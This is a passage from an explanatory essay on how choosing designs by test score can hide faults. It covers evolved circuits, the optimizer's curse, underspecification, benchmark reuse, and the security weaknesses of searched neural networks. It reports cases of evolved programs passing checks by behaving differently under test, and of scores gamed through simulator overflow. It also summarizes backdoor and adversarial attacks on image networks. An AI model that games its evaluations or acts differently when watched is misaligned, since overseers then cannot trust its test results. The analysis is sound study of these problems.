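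A newer experiment matched the legend more closely. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, evolved a circuit on a modern FPGA to produce a set number of pulses per second. On two of three other chips of the same model, the circuit gave no output, and on the third it ran at a completely different frequency. Heating the original chip to 62 °C raised the frequency enormously until the output dropped to zero. After refrigeration, the circuit produced nothing for several minutes, until it warmed up.

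The same group had loaded a simple hand-designed oscillator onto four of these chips. It ran on all of them, at frequencies within about 6 percent of one another. This comparison is useful but small, because it has only one circuit on each side and the hand-designed oscillator had no target frequency to meet. The evolved circuit was also unsteady on its own chip, where it could miss its target by 100 pulses per second. The score depended only on the number of pulses in one second, not on whether they were evenly spaced.

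### What the analysis could explain

Thompson and a colleague, Paul Layzell, later spent months studying the tone circuit. The subtitle of their 1999 article, *Analysis of Unconventional Evolved Electronics*, is a question about whether people need to understand bizarre circuits that work. They found that the circuit responds to how long the input voltage stays high, which is half a thousandth of a second for the low tone and a tenth of that for the high one. Strangely, the circuit does nothing for almost all of that time. Its feedback loops settle into a fixed state within 20 billionths of a second of the input going high and stay there until the input drops. The output then takes the right value within 200 billionths of a second.

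So something must store the length of the pulse while every part of the circuit that Thompson and Layzell could observe is still. They ruled out slow heating of the chip and stray pulses too short to see. Neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate components reproduced the behavior. They guessed that some unknown part of the chip was slowly gaining or losing electric charge, but they couldn't confirm it. They did work out how the rest of the circuit turns this small effect into a clean output. They explained the influence of the unconnected cells by noting that these lie along the path of some especially sensitive signals and slightly change the signals' timing.

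Circuits with feedback can run normally for a long time and then abruptly start to behave differently, and a test lasting a few seconds would almost never show it. Thompson and Layzell's partial explanation let them conclude that the tone circuit was highly unlikely to fail this way. The circuit returns to the same fixed state every time its input goes high, so problems cannot build up from one cycle to the next. They still did not know how the circuit measures time.

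### Several chips at once

As a remedy, Thompson had proposed in the original paper testing every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. In a first attempt, he evolved the final population from the tone experiment further on five chips kept at the limits of the conditions they were supposed to tolerate. This produced some robustness in four out of five cases.

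In *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design*, Thompson and Layzell (2000) then evolved a new tone circuit, aiming for robustness. Silva and Floriano's (2009) lecture slides, *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronic Design*, describe the method. The program kept only one circuit at a time, made three random changes to it, tested the result on four chips at once, and undid the changes if the score fell. The score was the lowest of the four chips' results, after a penalty for flickering. This meant a circuit couldn't make up for failing on one chip by doing well on the other three, as it could have if the results were averaged.

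The resulting circuit worked almost perfectly and tolerated changes in temperature. An ordinary digital simulation behaved exactly as the real circuit did, which suggests that the circuit no longer relied on peculiarities of the silicon. Engineers could therefore predict its behavior much better than that of the first circuit, although Silva and Floriano write that nobody can explain exactly why it works.

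It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from using four chips, because Thompson and Layzell also gave the circuit a 6 MHz clock signal. The search could use or ignore the clock, and the final circuit used it. A steady clock removes much of the reason for a circuit's behavior to depend on temperature. Four chips are also only a sample of the chips the circuit might run on. Thompson had warned in 1996 that success was not certain, because no one can expose an evolving circuit to every combination of conditions.

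Varying the tests does not always work, either. Julian Miller and Peter Thomson evolved circuits to multiply two three-bit numbers, a task with only 64 possible inputs. When they tested candidates on only some of the inputs, the search never found a circuit that was right on all 64, even if they drew a fresh random selection for every generation. In multiplication, a correct answer for one pair of numbers is little evidence that the circuit will get the next pair right. Some circuits evolved to calculate square roots gave acceptable answers even though some cases had been missing from the tests, because those cases concerned the last digits, where a mistake makes little difference.

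Sometimes engineers accept the dependence and work around it. Tech Briefs describes a logic gate evolved to work at 27 °C, which gave more and more spurious output as the temperature rose to 180 °C. The engineers then evolved another gate for 180 °C. They planned a set of circuits that would each cover part of the temperature range. This seems sensible as long as somebody knows which condition matters and can measure it while the circuit is running.

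### An antenna in space

NASA's Space Technology 5 mission, which launched three miniature satellites in 2006, used an evolved antenna. Jason Lohn, Gregory Hornby and Derek Linden developed it at the Ames Research Center. Each candidate design was a list of instructions for bending a wire, such as how far to extend it and how sharply to turn. A standard electromagnetic simulator calculated how well each shape would send and receive at the required frequencies and in the required directions. The winning antennas looked like bent paper clips.

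A contractor had designed a conventional antenna with four wires wound into a helix. On a mock-up of the satellite, a pair of evolved antennas reached 93 percent efficiency, compared with 38 percent for a pair of the conventional ones. The evolved design also took less work, about three person-months compared with five. NASA then changed the mission's orbit, which changed the directions the antenna had to cover. The team adjusted the score and had a new design within about a month, and that version flew.

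Nobody could say what each bend in the wire was for, but this mattered much less than it would have for Thompson's first circuit. Engineers know the equations that govern a wire antenna, and the simulator solves them as accurately for an irregular shape as for a regular one. The team also built prototypes and measured them in a chamber that absorbs radio echoes, and the flight antennas went through vibration and thermal vacuum tests before launch. These checks were not part of the evolutionary search, so they could have exposed a shape that scored well only because of an error in the simulator.

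John Koza's group evolved many circuits in a respected simulator but could not build some of them, because they relied on currents far too large for real components. The simulator also assumed a temperature of exactly 27 °C. Adrian Stoica's group had the opposite problem, as circuits it evolved on real hardware often failed in simulation. The group therefore tested some candidates in each generation on hardware and others in the simulator, so that a design had to work in both to survive for long.

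### Whatever is regular in the test

In all these cases, candidates came to depend on whatever stayed the same during scoring, whether or not anyone had meant it to matter. This dependence can extend to things outside the device. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) describes how Layzell and Jon Bird tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady rhythm, from a handful of transistors. A few of the circuits produced the steady output they wanted, but one had no internal feedback loop to generate it. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* explains that this circuit was acting as a radio, picking up signals from nearby computers and amplifying them. It would have passed repeated tests in that laboratory but failed in a room with no computers nearby.

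In 2018 Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and many colleagues published *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of stories of this kind that researchers had mostly shared by word of mouth. In one, Robert Feldt evolved programs to control the brakes that stop an aircraft when it lands, and programs scored higher for putting less force on the plane. Some got perfect scores by applying a force so large that it would have killed the pilot. The simulator couldn't store such a large number, so it overflowed and came out as zero. Bloch's binary search had failed through the same kind of overflow, but that error caused a crash that people eventually noticed, while this one produced a top score.

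In another case, Charles Ofria was studying populations of small computer programs that copy themselves, and wanted to prevent them from evolving to copy faster. After each mutation, he tested the new program alone in a separate environment and deleted it if it copied faster than its parent. Copying speeds leveled off for a while, then began to rise again. The test environment supplied different inputs from the main one, and some programs passed because they copied slowly on the test inputs but quickly on the others. After Ofria made the inputs match, programs evolved that copied quickly only some of the time, at random, so a few always passed the test by chance.

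These programs were far too simple to plan a deception, but Ofria's filter deleted every program that copied itself quickly during the test, so the fast copiers that remained were those whose speed depended on something absent from the test. A strict test can therefore concentrate the failures it does not detect, at least when the search keeps supplying new candidates.

These methods aren't constrained by what people expect, which also leads to real discoveries. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the 2018 collection, presents 26 cases from across machine learning. In one, David Silver recalls how the Go program AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself for 40 days. It rediscovered the standard corner openings that people had refined over centuries, then replaced some of them with its own. Top players now study and use the new openings. In a less encouraging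 case, a game-playing system appeared to succeed by seeking out drug-induced hallucinations inside a video game.

Go is an unusually safe place for such a search because the rules are the same in training as in a real match. A strange move that wins against strong opponents is a good move, though it could have weaknesses those opponents did not find. Ofria's test environment and Feldt's simulator, however, differed from the settings they represented, and the winning candidates were the ones that benefited from the difference.

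People can sometimes explain such discoveries afterwards. Miller and his colleagues evolved circuits for adding one-bit and two-bit numbers, compared the successful designs, and recognized a general method of carrying digits from one position to the next. Engineers had long known this method, but nobody had built it into the search. It would have been harder to recognize from a single design.

### How much do the stories prove?

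Dharna and colleagues documented their cases more carefully than most people who tell such stories. Sixteen of their 26 accounts are new and come directly from the researchers involved. The rest come from interviews and publications, some with added details from the people who did the work. They mostly left out staged tests of whether an AI system will deceive or blackmail someone, and focused on behavior that surprised researchers working on something else. The cases are therefore good evidence that such behavior occurs without anyone trying to provoke it.

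These stories are poor evidence of how often such surprises happen. The collection draws on the work of over 100 researchers, but nobody counted how many searches they ran, or how many produced an unsurprising design that worked. Dharna and colleagues call unexpected behavior "commonplace" in modern AI. They may be right, but 26 cases chosen for being surprising can't establish it. Hidden failures could also be more common than the stories suggest, since people can only report the failures they notice. Bird and Layzell's oscillator, for example, would have counted as a success if they had never asked how it produced its signal.

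The collections also contain no matching stories about systems that people designed and could explain. Such stories are easy to find, such as the collapse of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, but it would be just as hard to know how many bridges stayed up for each one that fell.

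## Why would choosing by score let hidden faults through?

We can use probability theory to work out when choosing by score is likely to hide a fault, which we can't learn from stories of surprising failures. The calculations are short, and they apply to anyone who tries many things and keeps the best.

### Lucky winners

Suppose a search scores 1,000 candidates. Their true quality follows a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1, so about two thirds of them lie between −1 and +1. Each measurement adds a random error with the same average and standard deviation. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 4.6. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so on average only half of the winning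 score, about 2.3, is true quality, and the other half is error.

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) adds that the estimate of the winner's value is too optimistic, but the choice itself is not bad. A random candidate would average zero, and even a search with perfect measurements would have reached only 3.24. Better measurement improves both the choice and the estimate. If the search tested every candidate four times and averaged the results, the winner's true quality would rise to about 2.9 and the luck in its score would fall to about 0.7.

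The luck matters less when one option really is better than the others. Smith and Winkler give an example with three options, whose estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1. If all three are equally good, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 on average. Smith and Winkler first reported that this fell to 0.22 when the options' true values were one unit apart. After a reader found an error in their simulation, *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) raised the figure to 0.54.

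Language models that revise their own instructions show this effect. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had models write four new versions of an instruction at a time and keep the best one if it beat the current version on a small test. With a 16-question test, the final scores were 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 held-out questions. With 256 questions, they were 1 to 5 points higher. After the first rewrite, only 4 to 39 percent of the new versions were real improvements. In theory, a loop like this could get steadily worse while showing a gain at every step. Hu and Tang saw some decline in early runs, but not in their preregistered runs.

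Using a model that people can read does not prevent this. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) examines studies that use a predictive model to choose a policy and then use a model to estimate the policy's benefit. Linear regression also produces imaginary gains, even though anyone can inspect every coefficient, and these gains may be larger than those from black-box methods.

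The errors discussed so far have been pure chance, and a fresh test of the winner would expose them. In engineering, a test can also miss the same fault every time. In *WingBench* (2026), AI agents design aircraft wings, and a fast approximate model scores the designs in place of a full simulation. This model is least accurate for wings unlike those in its training data, and the search tends to move toward such wings. A flaw lowers a wing's score only if the model can detect it, so the search favors flaws that the model can't detect. Running the same model again would give the same wrong score.

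### When the score leaves something out

Now suppose the measurements are perfect but leave out something that matters, such as how a bridge deck behaves in the wind. Let *r* be the correlation between this hidden property, *h*, and the score, *s*. If both are scaled to have an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1, then *h* = *rs* + √(1 − *r*²)*z*, where *z* is the part of *h* that has nothing to do with the score, scaled the same way. Choosing the highest *s* leaves the average of *z* at zero, so the winner's hidden property shifts on average by *r* times the expected highest score.

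*Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) approximates that highest score for *n* candidates as (0.2069 ln(ln *n*) + 0.942)⁴. This is about 1.54 for 10 candidates and 3.24 for 1,000. The table below uses these values and gives the chance that the winner has a serious fault, defined here as a hidden property more than two standard deviations below average. About 2.3 percent of all candidates have such a fault.

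| Correlation *r* | Average shift, best of 10 | Average shift, best of 1,000 | Serious fault, best of 10 | Serious fault, best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | −0.46 | −0.97 | 6% | 14% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| +0.3 | +0.46 | +0.97 | 0.6% | 0.1% |

Choosing by score makes hidden faults more likely only when higher scores tend to come with worse qualities that the score doesn't measure. If that tendency is fairly weak, the top scorer among 1,000 candidates is still about six times as likely as a random one to have a serious fault. If higher scores instead tend to come with better unmeasured qualities, and the correlation is equally weak, choosing by score makes serious faults rare even though nobody looked for them.

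The harm grows slowly with the number of candidates. *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions for the Mean* (DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov, 2014) gives an expected highest score of 3.85 for 10,000 candidates and 4.86 for a million. Going from a thousand candidates to a million increases the shift by only half.

The same formula applies to a person who keeps adjusting a design until it passes a test, because it depends on the number of tries and the correlation, not on whether a person or a program does the trying. An engineer who tries ten adjustments and keeps the best gets nearly half the shift that a program gets from trying a thousand. Knowing how each adjustment works helps only if the engineer uses that knowledge to try different things or to measure something else.

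Trade-offs usually arise because improving the hidden property uses more of something that the score measures. Making the Tacoma Narrows bridge stiffer against wind would have required more steel, which Moisseiff was trying to save. A program that skips a safety check runs faster. Other properties tend to improve together. For example, a measuring instrument chosen for its accuracy on some measurements tends to be more accurate on others too.

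The correlation may also change as a search goes on. Most random circuits do nothing useful, so among them a higher score probably goes with better performance of every kind. Among circuits that already work well, the easy improvements are gone, and raising the score further may require making something it leaves out worse. A correlation measured early in a search could therefore make people too confident in the score.

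Even a correlation of zero doesn't guarantee safety. It means the winner's hidden property is no better or worse than an average candidate's. If the winner replaces a system that people spent years making safe, it may be much less safe than that system.

### Equal scores, different behavior

Machine learning has many cases where the correlation is close to zero. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data. The process returns one of these models more or less arbitrarily, and the models may behave very differently in use. Gatmiry and colleagues' sorting networks, which all had perfect scores, are a small example.

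D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a standard image-recognition network on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. The copies differed only in the random numbers used in training. On ordinary held-out photographs, their accuracy averaged 75.9 percent, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, it averaged 19.7 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Someone who saw only a copy's score on ordinary photographs could not tell how well it would handle pixelated ones.

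The same problem appeared in medical software. Ten copies of a network for detecting diabetic eye disease did about equally well on the standard test, but differed more on pictures from a type of camera that had not appeared in training. Two of the copies gave equally reliable probabilities for the four familiar camera types, but their reliability clearly differed for the fifth. A hospital with the new camera might get a good copy or a bad one, and the developer's usual test would not distinguish them.

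This can happen even with simple models. D'Amour and colleagues also built 1,000 formulas that predict pressure inside the eye from a weighted sum of a person's genetic variants. Many variants occur together so regularly that a formula can use one in place of another with almost no loss of accuracy. The formulas did about equally well on British people in the UK Biobank, a large medical database, but varied much more on people the study classed as non-British. The rank correlation between the formulas' results in the two groups was only 0.135. Although the formulas were easy to read, nobody knew which variants affected eye pressure and which merely tended to occur alongside those that did.

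A fault that directly raises the score is different. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer network that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The ink did help predict the diagnosis in the test photographs, so searching harder for accuracy would have made the network depend on it more. The remedy is to remove the ink from the photographs. With the eye-disease network, a developer could instead train several copies, test them on the new camera and keep the best one. D'Amour and colleagues think that requiring this kind of good behavior need not reduce ordinary accuracy.

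### Tuned to the expected fire

Optimization can make even a carefully designed and fully understood system fragile. Carlson and Doyle illustrate this in *Highly Optimized Tolerance* with a model forest on a 32-by-32 grid, where each square either holds a tree or is empty. When a spark lands on a tree, the fire burns that tree and every tree connected to it through neighboring squares. The aim is to have as many trees as possible left after an average fire. Sparks are much more common in some parts of the grid, and the designer knows which parts.

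Carlson and Doyle tried two ways of planting the forest. In one, they calculated the best positions for straight firebreaks. In the other, which resembles evolution, a program added one tree at a time wherever it would help most. Both methods produced dense forests with small blocks of trees where sparks were common and large blocks where they were rare. The second method left over 90 percent of the grid covered with trees after an average fire.

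A simplified version with made-up numbers shows how a forest tuned to one pattern of fires can lose more trees when the pattern changes. Suppose a forest has 1,000 trees, 90 percent of fires start in one half of it, and firebreaks can divide it into 20 blocks. With equal blocks of 50 trees, every fire burns 50 trees. The best arrangement has 15 blocks of about 33 trees in the risky half and five blocks of 100 in the other, which reduces the average loss to 40. But if fires become equally common everywhere, the average loss in this tuned forest rises to 67, while the forest with equal blocks still loses 50.

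The tuned forests in Carlson and Doyle's model were also sensitive to small mistakes in construction. One tree in a firebreak is enough to let a fire through. A randomly planted forest does not depend on any particular gap, but its fires are much larger on average. *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013) describes such systems as "robust-yet-fragile" and applies the idea to living things. An organism may tolerate large changes in its environment and still die when an infection damages the mechanism that gives it this tolerance.

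The forest with straight firebreaks is about as easy to explain as a design can be, but it is fragile in the same way as the one that grew step by step. Both are fragile because they fit one pattern of sparks so closely. Carlson and Doyle note that engineers often deal with this by accepting less than the best possible performance. In the simplified forest, equal blocks lose ten extra trees per fire when the forecast is right, but their losses do not rise when it is wrong.

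### Years of test reuse and little overfitting

If choosing by score is so risky, machine learning should have run into serious trouble long ago, because researchers spent about a decade tuning image classifiers on the same few test sets and publishing the versions that scored best. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked the results in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by building new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a collection of smaller images, following the original procedures as closely as they could.

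Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on the new ImageNet test and by 3 to 15 points on the new CIFAR-10 test, but the pattern did not look like overfitting. Later models had gone through more rounds of selection on the old tests, so if their gains were mostly luck, their lead over earlier models should have shrunk on the new ones. Instead, their lead grew. Each point of improvement on the old ImageNet test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one, and each point on the old CIFAR-10 test corresponded to 1.7. The rankings barely changed. AlexNet, a famous early network, came 64th on both versions of ImageNet.

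Much of the ImageNet drop came from the optimizer's curse, which had affected the choice of photographs for the new test. Recht and colleagues had asked online workers whether each photograph matched its label, then picked new photographs with approval rates similar to those of the old ones. With only about ten workers per photograph, some unclear pictures got high ratings by chance. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) compare this to flipping ordinary coins ten times each and keeping those that always land heads, which look two-headed until someone flips them again. When 40 new workers rated each photograph, the average approval was 85.2 percent for the old ones and 80.7 percent for the new ones. Correcting for this explained all but about 3.6 points of the original 11.7-point drop.

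Competitions on the website Kaggle are a cleaner test, because the organizers usually divide the test data at random. Contestants see their scores on one part during the contest, and their scores on the other part decide the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, compared the two scores in 120 competitions. The most popular ones had up to 35,000 submissions, but any overfitting usually changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. Most of the exceptions had very small test sets. In one, the part scored during the contest had only 90 examples, and in another, all the data came from seven people.

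The theory of lucky winners fits these results well once we account for test size. The competition with the most submissions had about 249,000 public test examples. Accuracy measured on a test that large has a random error of at most 0.1 points. Even if all 35,000 submissions had been equally good, the top score would have been only about 0.4 points too high. With 16 examples, the random error can be as large as 12.5 points, and the best of ten equally good candidates could look 19 points better than it is. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum.

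These figures wrongly treat the submissions as independent guesses. People can use each score to learn a little about the hidden answers, so in theory they could overfit far more. But *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) finds that image classifiers are very similar to one another, which leaves fewer chances for one to score well by luck.

The overfitting may also be mild because successful methods are easy to describe. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, had AI agents develop models on eight datasets, then condensed each winning method into a prompt of at most 32 or 64 tokens (words or pieces of words). New agents who received only the prompt and the training data could largely reproduce the results. A prompt that short has little room for quirks of the test. When they instead let agents see the validation data (the examples used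 to choose between models) and told them to maximize the score above all else, the agents overfitted badly. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10 percent better than the held-out result. New agents working from short prompts could not reproduce those advantages.

Overfitting also remains a problem for some AI agents that enter machine-learning contests. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which agents would have won medals 9 to 13 percentage points more often if they had picked their final entries by hidden test score. Some of that difference is luck, since picking by the hidden score also favors entries that happen to do well on that test.

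The ImageNet and Kaggle results make it very unlikely that most of the progress on large, heavily used tests was an illusion, but they don't exclude every kind of overfitting. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that reusing the tests might have lowered every model's real accuracy by about the same amount, which would leave the rankings and the gains unchanged.

Neither study provides much evidence about properties that the tests leave out. Recht and colleagues wanted their new photographs to be as similar as possible to the old ones, and Kaggle's two sets of test data normally come from the same pool. The two scores in each study therefore measured nearly the same thing, so improving one improved the other. But D'Amour and colleagues also used ImageNet, and the scores of the 50 networks they compared differed by several points once the pictures were pixelated. In one Kaggle contest, about detecting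 surfaces with a robot, the organizers had not split the data in a properly random way, and the two scores diverged substantially. Roelofs and colleagues conclude that such changes in the data may be a more pressing problem than test reuse.

### Predicting the trade-offs

Whether search does harm depends on how the score correlates with a hidden property, and nobody can work that out from the scores alone. Once people know which property to worry about, they can estimate the correlation by measuring that property in a sample of candidates, without any theory of how the system works. Often the hard part is thinking of the property, and understanding the system helps with that. Someone who knows that a circuit like Thompson's keeps time by the speed of its own components will think of testing it at other temperatures.

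Understanding where a system will be used can be enough to foresee a hidden fault. The eye-disease researchers did not need to know how their network worked to realize that clinics have different cameras. But an explanation only helps people predict the trade-offs it covers, and Moisseiff's explanation did not cover a moving deck.

D'Amour and colleagues give an example in which the explanation is complete but the data are still not enough to choose between forecasts. In a standard model of an epidemic, early infections grow at a rate of *β* − 1/*D*, where *β* is the rate of transmission and *D* is the number of days a person stays infectious. Cases grow by about 10 percent a day if *β* is 0.3 and *D* is 5, and equally fast if *β* is 0.15 and *D* is 20. But about 6 percent of the population is infected at the peak in the first case, and about 30 percent in the second. Held-out case counts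 from the same early weeks would fit both forecasts equally well. Forecasters can see from the equation that they need to know how long people stay infectious, which doctors can measure by following patients. A neural network trained only on the early case counts could be just as wrong about the peak, and forecasters would find it much harder to work out from the network what to measure next.

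## Do automatically searched neural networks hide more weaknesses than hand-designed ones?

Choosing networks by score does the most harm when higher-scoring networks tend to have a weakness that the score doesn't measure. Image recognition is a good place to look for this tendency because people have designed many networks by hand for the same tasks on which others have used search programs, so researchers can attack both kinds and count the failures. Most developers, though, run a more modest search over training settings.

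### Searching for settings

A hyperparameter is a setting that a developer chooses before training starts, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the network's internal numbers, or weights. The only way to find out how good a setting is is to train a model with it. A tuning program therefore trains one model for each setting, measures each model on validation data, and keeps the setting whose model did best. O'Reilly's *Chapter 4. Hyperparameter Tuning* recommends finishing by training a new model with the winning setting on all the data.

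Grid search tries every combination of a few chosen values for each hyperparameter. With five values for each of six hyperparameters, it takes 15,625 training runs. Random search draws combinations at random from the same ranges and usually needs far fewer runs. Each draw has a 95 percent chance of missing the best 5 percent of settings, so the chance that 60 independent draws all miss them is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6 percent. The chance that at least one draw is among the best 5 percent is therefore about 95 percent, however many hyperparameters there are.

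The calculation doesn't measure how good the best 5 percent of settings are. If only one setting in a thousand works well, 60 draws have about a 6 percent chance of including one. O'Reilly's chapter argues that such cases should be rare, since a good model should not be overly sensitive to its settings.

In *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, Bergstra and Bengio (2012) explain why grid search wastes so many trials. If only one of two hyperparameters matters, a grid of nine trials tests just three values of it, while nine random trials test nine. On most of their data sets only a few hyperparameters mattered much, but which ones mattered varied between data sets, so an expert who had learned which settings to watch on one task could easily watch the wrong ones on another. In a test with 32 hyperparameters, random search matched a careful mix of expert judgment and grid search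 on four of seven data sets and beat it on one.

Model-guided search uses the results so far to predict the scores of untried settings, then tests the one with the largest expected improvement. This can save a lot of computing. But it predicts only the score, so a developer can find an excellent setting without learning why it works so well.

Luck affects the results of all three methods. Google's *Quasi-random search* describes simulated searches of different lengths for a standard image network. Results varied much more after six trials than after 20. Retraining the same network with new random numbers changed its error rate of 23 percent by about 0.1 percentage points. The difference between a lucky search and an unlucky one was probably larger than that, even after 20 trials.

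A longer search can also end with a worse model. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) uses "overtuning" for cases where a search replaces a setting with one that scores better on validation data but worse on held-out data. The paper reanalyzes records from seven earlier studies. In about 38 percent of the searches, tuning never improved the held-out result by as much as 0.1 percentage points. Among the rest, about 60 percent showed no overtuning, and about 10 percent finished with a setting worse than the default or the first one tried.

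Overtuning is mostly a problem with small datasets, as expected when the winner of a search is chosen partly by luck. In the records that Schneider and colleagues studied most closely, going from 500 examples to 5,000 cut the odds of overtuning nearly in half. Repeated cross-validation, which validates on different parts of the data in turn, cut them by more than a third. Model-guided searches overtuned slightly more often than random ones, but when they did, the loss was about a quarter smaller.

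Fresh held-out data would expose overtuning, but not the weaknesses that matter in the comparison with hand-designed networks.

### Searching for a layout

Neural architecture search (NAS) automates the choice of a network's layout. Early programs trained thousands of candidates, and finding one good layout could take 2,000 to 3,150 days of computing on a single graphics processor. *DARTS* (Liu, Simonyan and Yang, 2018) reduced this to a few days with a method that many later programs copied.

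DARTS designs a small piece of network called a cell and stacks copies of it according to a template that people drew up. The cell has two inputs, four intermediate points and an output. Each intermediate point can receive information from every earlier point, and DARTS selects one of eight operations for each connection. Four are convolutions, which detect local patterns in the image, and two are forms of pooling, which summarize neighboring values. The other two are a skip connection, which passes information on unchanged, and "zero", which means no connection. In the finished cell, each intermediate point keeps two incoming connections, which leaves about a billion possible cells.

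Gradients cannot choose directly from a menu, since nothing lies halfway between a convolution and a skip connection. DARTS gets around this by putting all eight operations on every connection at once and mixing their outputs. Each operation *o* has an adjustable number *α*ₒ, and its share of the mixture is

exp(*α*ₒ) / Σ exp(*α*ₒ′),

where the sum runs over all the operations on that connection. This formula, the softmax, turns any set of numbers into positive shares that add up to one. Three operations with the numbers 2, 1 and 0 would get shares of about 67, 24 and 9 percent. A small change in one number now changes the network slightly, so the program can calculate which changes would reduce the error.

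The program has two kinds of numbers to find, the weights *w* inside the operations and the numbers *α* that set the mixture. Liu and colleagues state the goal on two levels:

minimize *L*_val(*w*\*(*α*), *α*) over *α*, where *w*\*(*α*) is the *w* that minimizes *L*_train(*w*, *α*).

Here *L*_train is the error on the training data and *L*_val is the error on the validation data, which isn't used to train the weights. The best layout is the one with the lowest *L*_val after its weights have been fully trained.

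Following this literally would mean fully training a network after every small change in *α*. DARTS takes a single training step instead. It replaces *w*\*(*α*) with *w* − *ξ*∇*L*_train(*w*, *α*), where *ξ* is the step size and ∇*L*_train is the gradient with respect to the weights, and evaluates the layout with those weights. It alternates between updating the weights and adjusting the mixture. At the end it keeps the operations with the largest shares and trains the resulting network from scratch.

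Liu and colleagues ran the search four times and kept the best cell. On CIFAR-10's small images, it had an error rate of 2.76 percent, about as good as an evolved network that had taken roughly a thousand times as much computing to find. The cell also worked well on ImageNet, which the search had never used.

### Ten against seven

*On the Security Risks of AutoML* (Pang, Xi and colleagues, 2021) provides the most direct comparison with hand-designed networks. It tests layouts from ten search methods, including DARTS and a baseline that picks a layout at random from the available options, against seven well-known hand-designed networks. The team trained all 17 the same way on three collections of small images.

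The two groups were about equally accurate on CIFAR-10, the easiest collection. The searched networks got 96.7 to 97.2 percent of pictures right, and the hand-designed ones 95.1 to 96.8 percent. The searched networks were generally better on ImageNet32, a selection of shrunken ImageNet pictures, so anyone choosing by accuracy would have had no reason to avoid them.

Pang and colleagues then attacked the networks in five ways. They altered pictures too slightly for a person to notice, so that a network would misclassify them. They mislabeled some of the training data. They planted backdoors, which make a network output a chosen label whenever a certain pattern appears in the picture. They tried to copy a network by querying it many times. They also tried to work out whether a particular picture had been in a network's training data.

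The searched networks generally did worse against all five. When the attackers altered CIFAR-10 pictures, they could make the searched networks choose the answer they had originally scored lowest more than 75 percent of the time. Backdoors worked nearly every time on most of the searched networks and lowered ordinary accuracy by less than 3 points. When a fifth of the labels were wrong on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, the searched networks lost about 4 points more accuracy than the hand-designed ones.

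The searched networks also seemed to fail on the same pictures. Out of 1,000 pictures, more than 300 fooled seven of the ten searched networks, while fewer than ten fooled all seven hand-designed ones. Pang and colleagues read this as a sign of a common cause, but the unequal group sizes weaken the evidence. If ten networks each failed independently on 75 percent of the pictures, about 250 pictures would fool exactly seven of them. If seven networks each failed independently on half the pictures, about eight would fool all seven. So a higher failure rate could produce most of the contrast without any shared flaw.

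There were exceptions to this pattern. Unlike the other searched networks, the one with a randomly picked layout was not consistently vulnerable to backdoors or to attacks that reveal the training data. On ImageNet32, the hand-designed networks also seemed more vulnerable to attacks that reveal the training data, perhaps because they overfitted this harder dataset.

The random layout is the most informative exception, because it came from the same menu and template as the others. It classified 96.7 percent of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, less than a percentage point below the best searched network. People had evidently built most of the accuracy into the menu and template before the search began. The search added a little accuracy and apparently much of the extra vulnerability.

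### Fast learners

Pang and colleagues blame the shortcut that makes these searches practical. DARTS scores a layout after one training step, and other popular programs also score candidates long before training is complete. The scores therefore favor networks that learn quickly, and the search can miss slower ones that might be just as accurate after full training.

A network learns quickly when small changes to its weights change the error smoothly and predictably, and when similar changes reduce the error on different pictures. Pang and colleagues found both properties in the searched networks. Before training, the variance across pictures in the direction of the best change was less than a hundredth as large in the searched networks as in the hand-designed ones.

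These properties also help an attacker. An attacker calculates how to change a picture to raise the network's error, much as a training program calculates how to change the weights to lower it. If the error changes smoothly, each calculation stays accurate for longer and the attacker makes faster progress. A network that fits its training data easily will also fit wrong labels easily. A network that behaves smoothly is also easier to copy, because there is less to learn.

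The researchers traced the fast learning to the shape of the searched cells, which tended to be wide and shallow, and to their skip connections, since most had more than one. To test this explanation, they made the DARTS cell deeper and replaced its skip connections with convolutions. The success rate of the attack that pushes a network toward its least likely answer fell from 86.7 percent to 65.6 percent, and that of backdoors fell from 99.9 percent to 84.2 percent.

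This is better evidence than the original comparison, because changing the suspected cause changed the result. But it comes from one family of cells on one collection of images, and the deeper cells used as a remedy lost more accuracy when some of the training labels were wrong. To get the search program itself to find such cells, Pang and colleagues suggest training each candidate for longer before judging it, which gives up some of the time the shortcut was meant to save.

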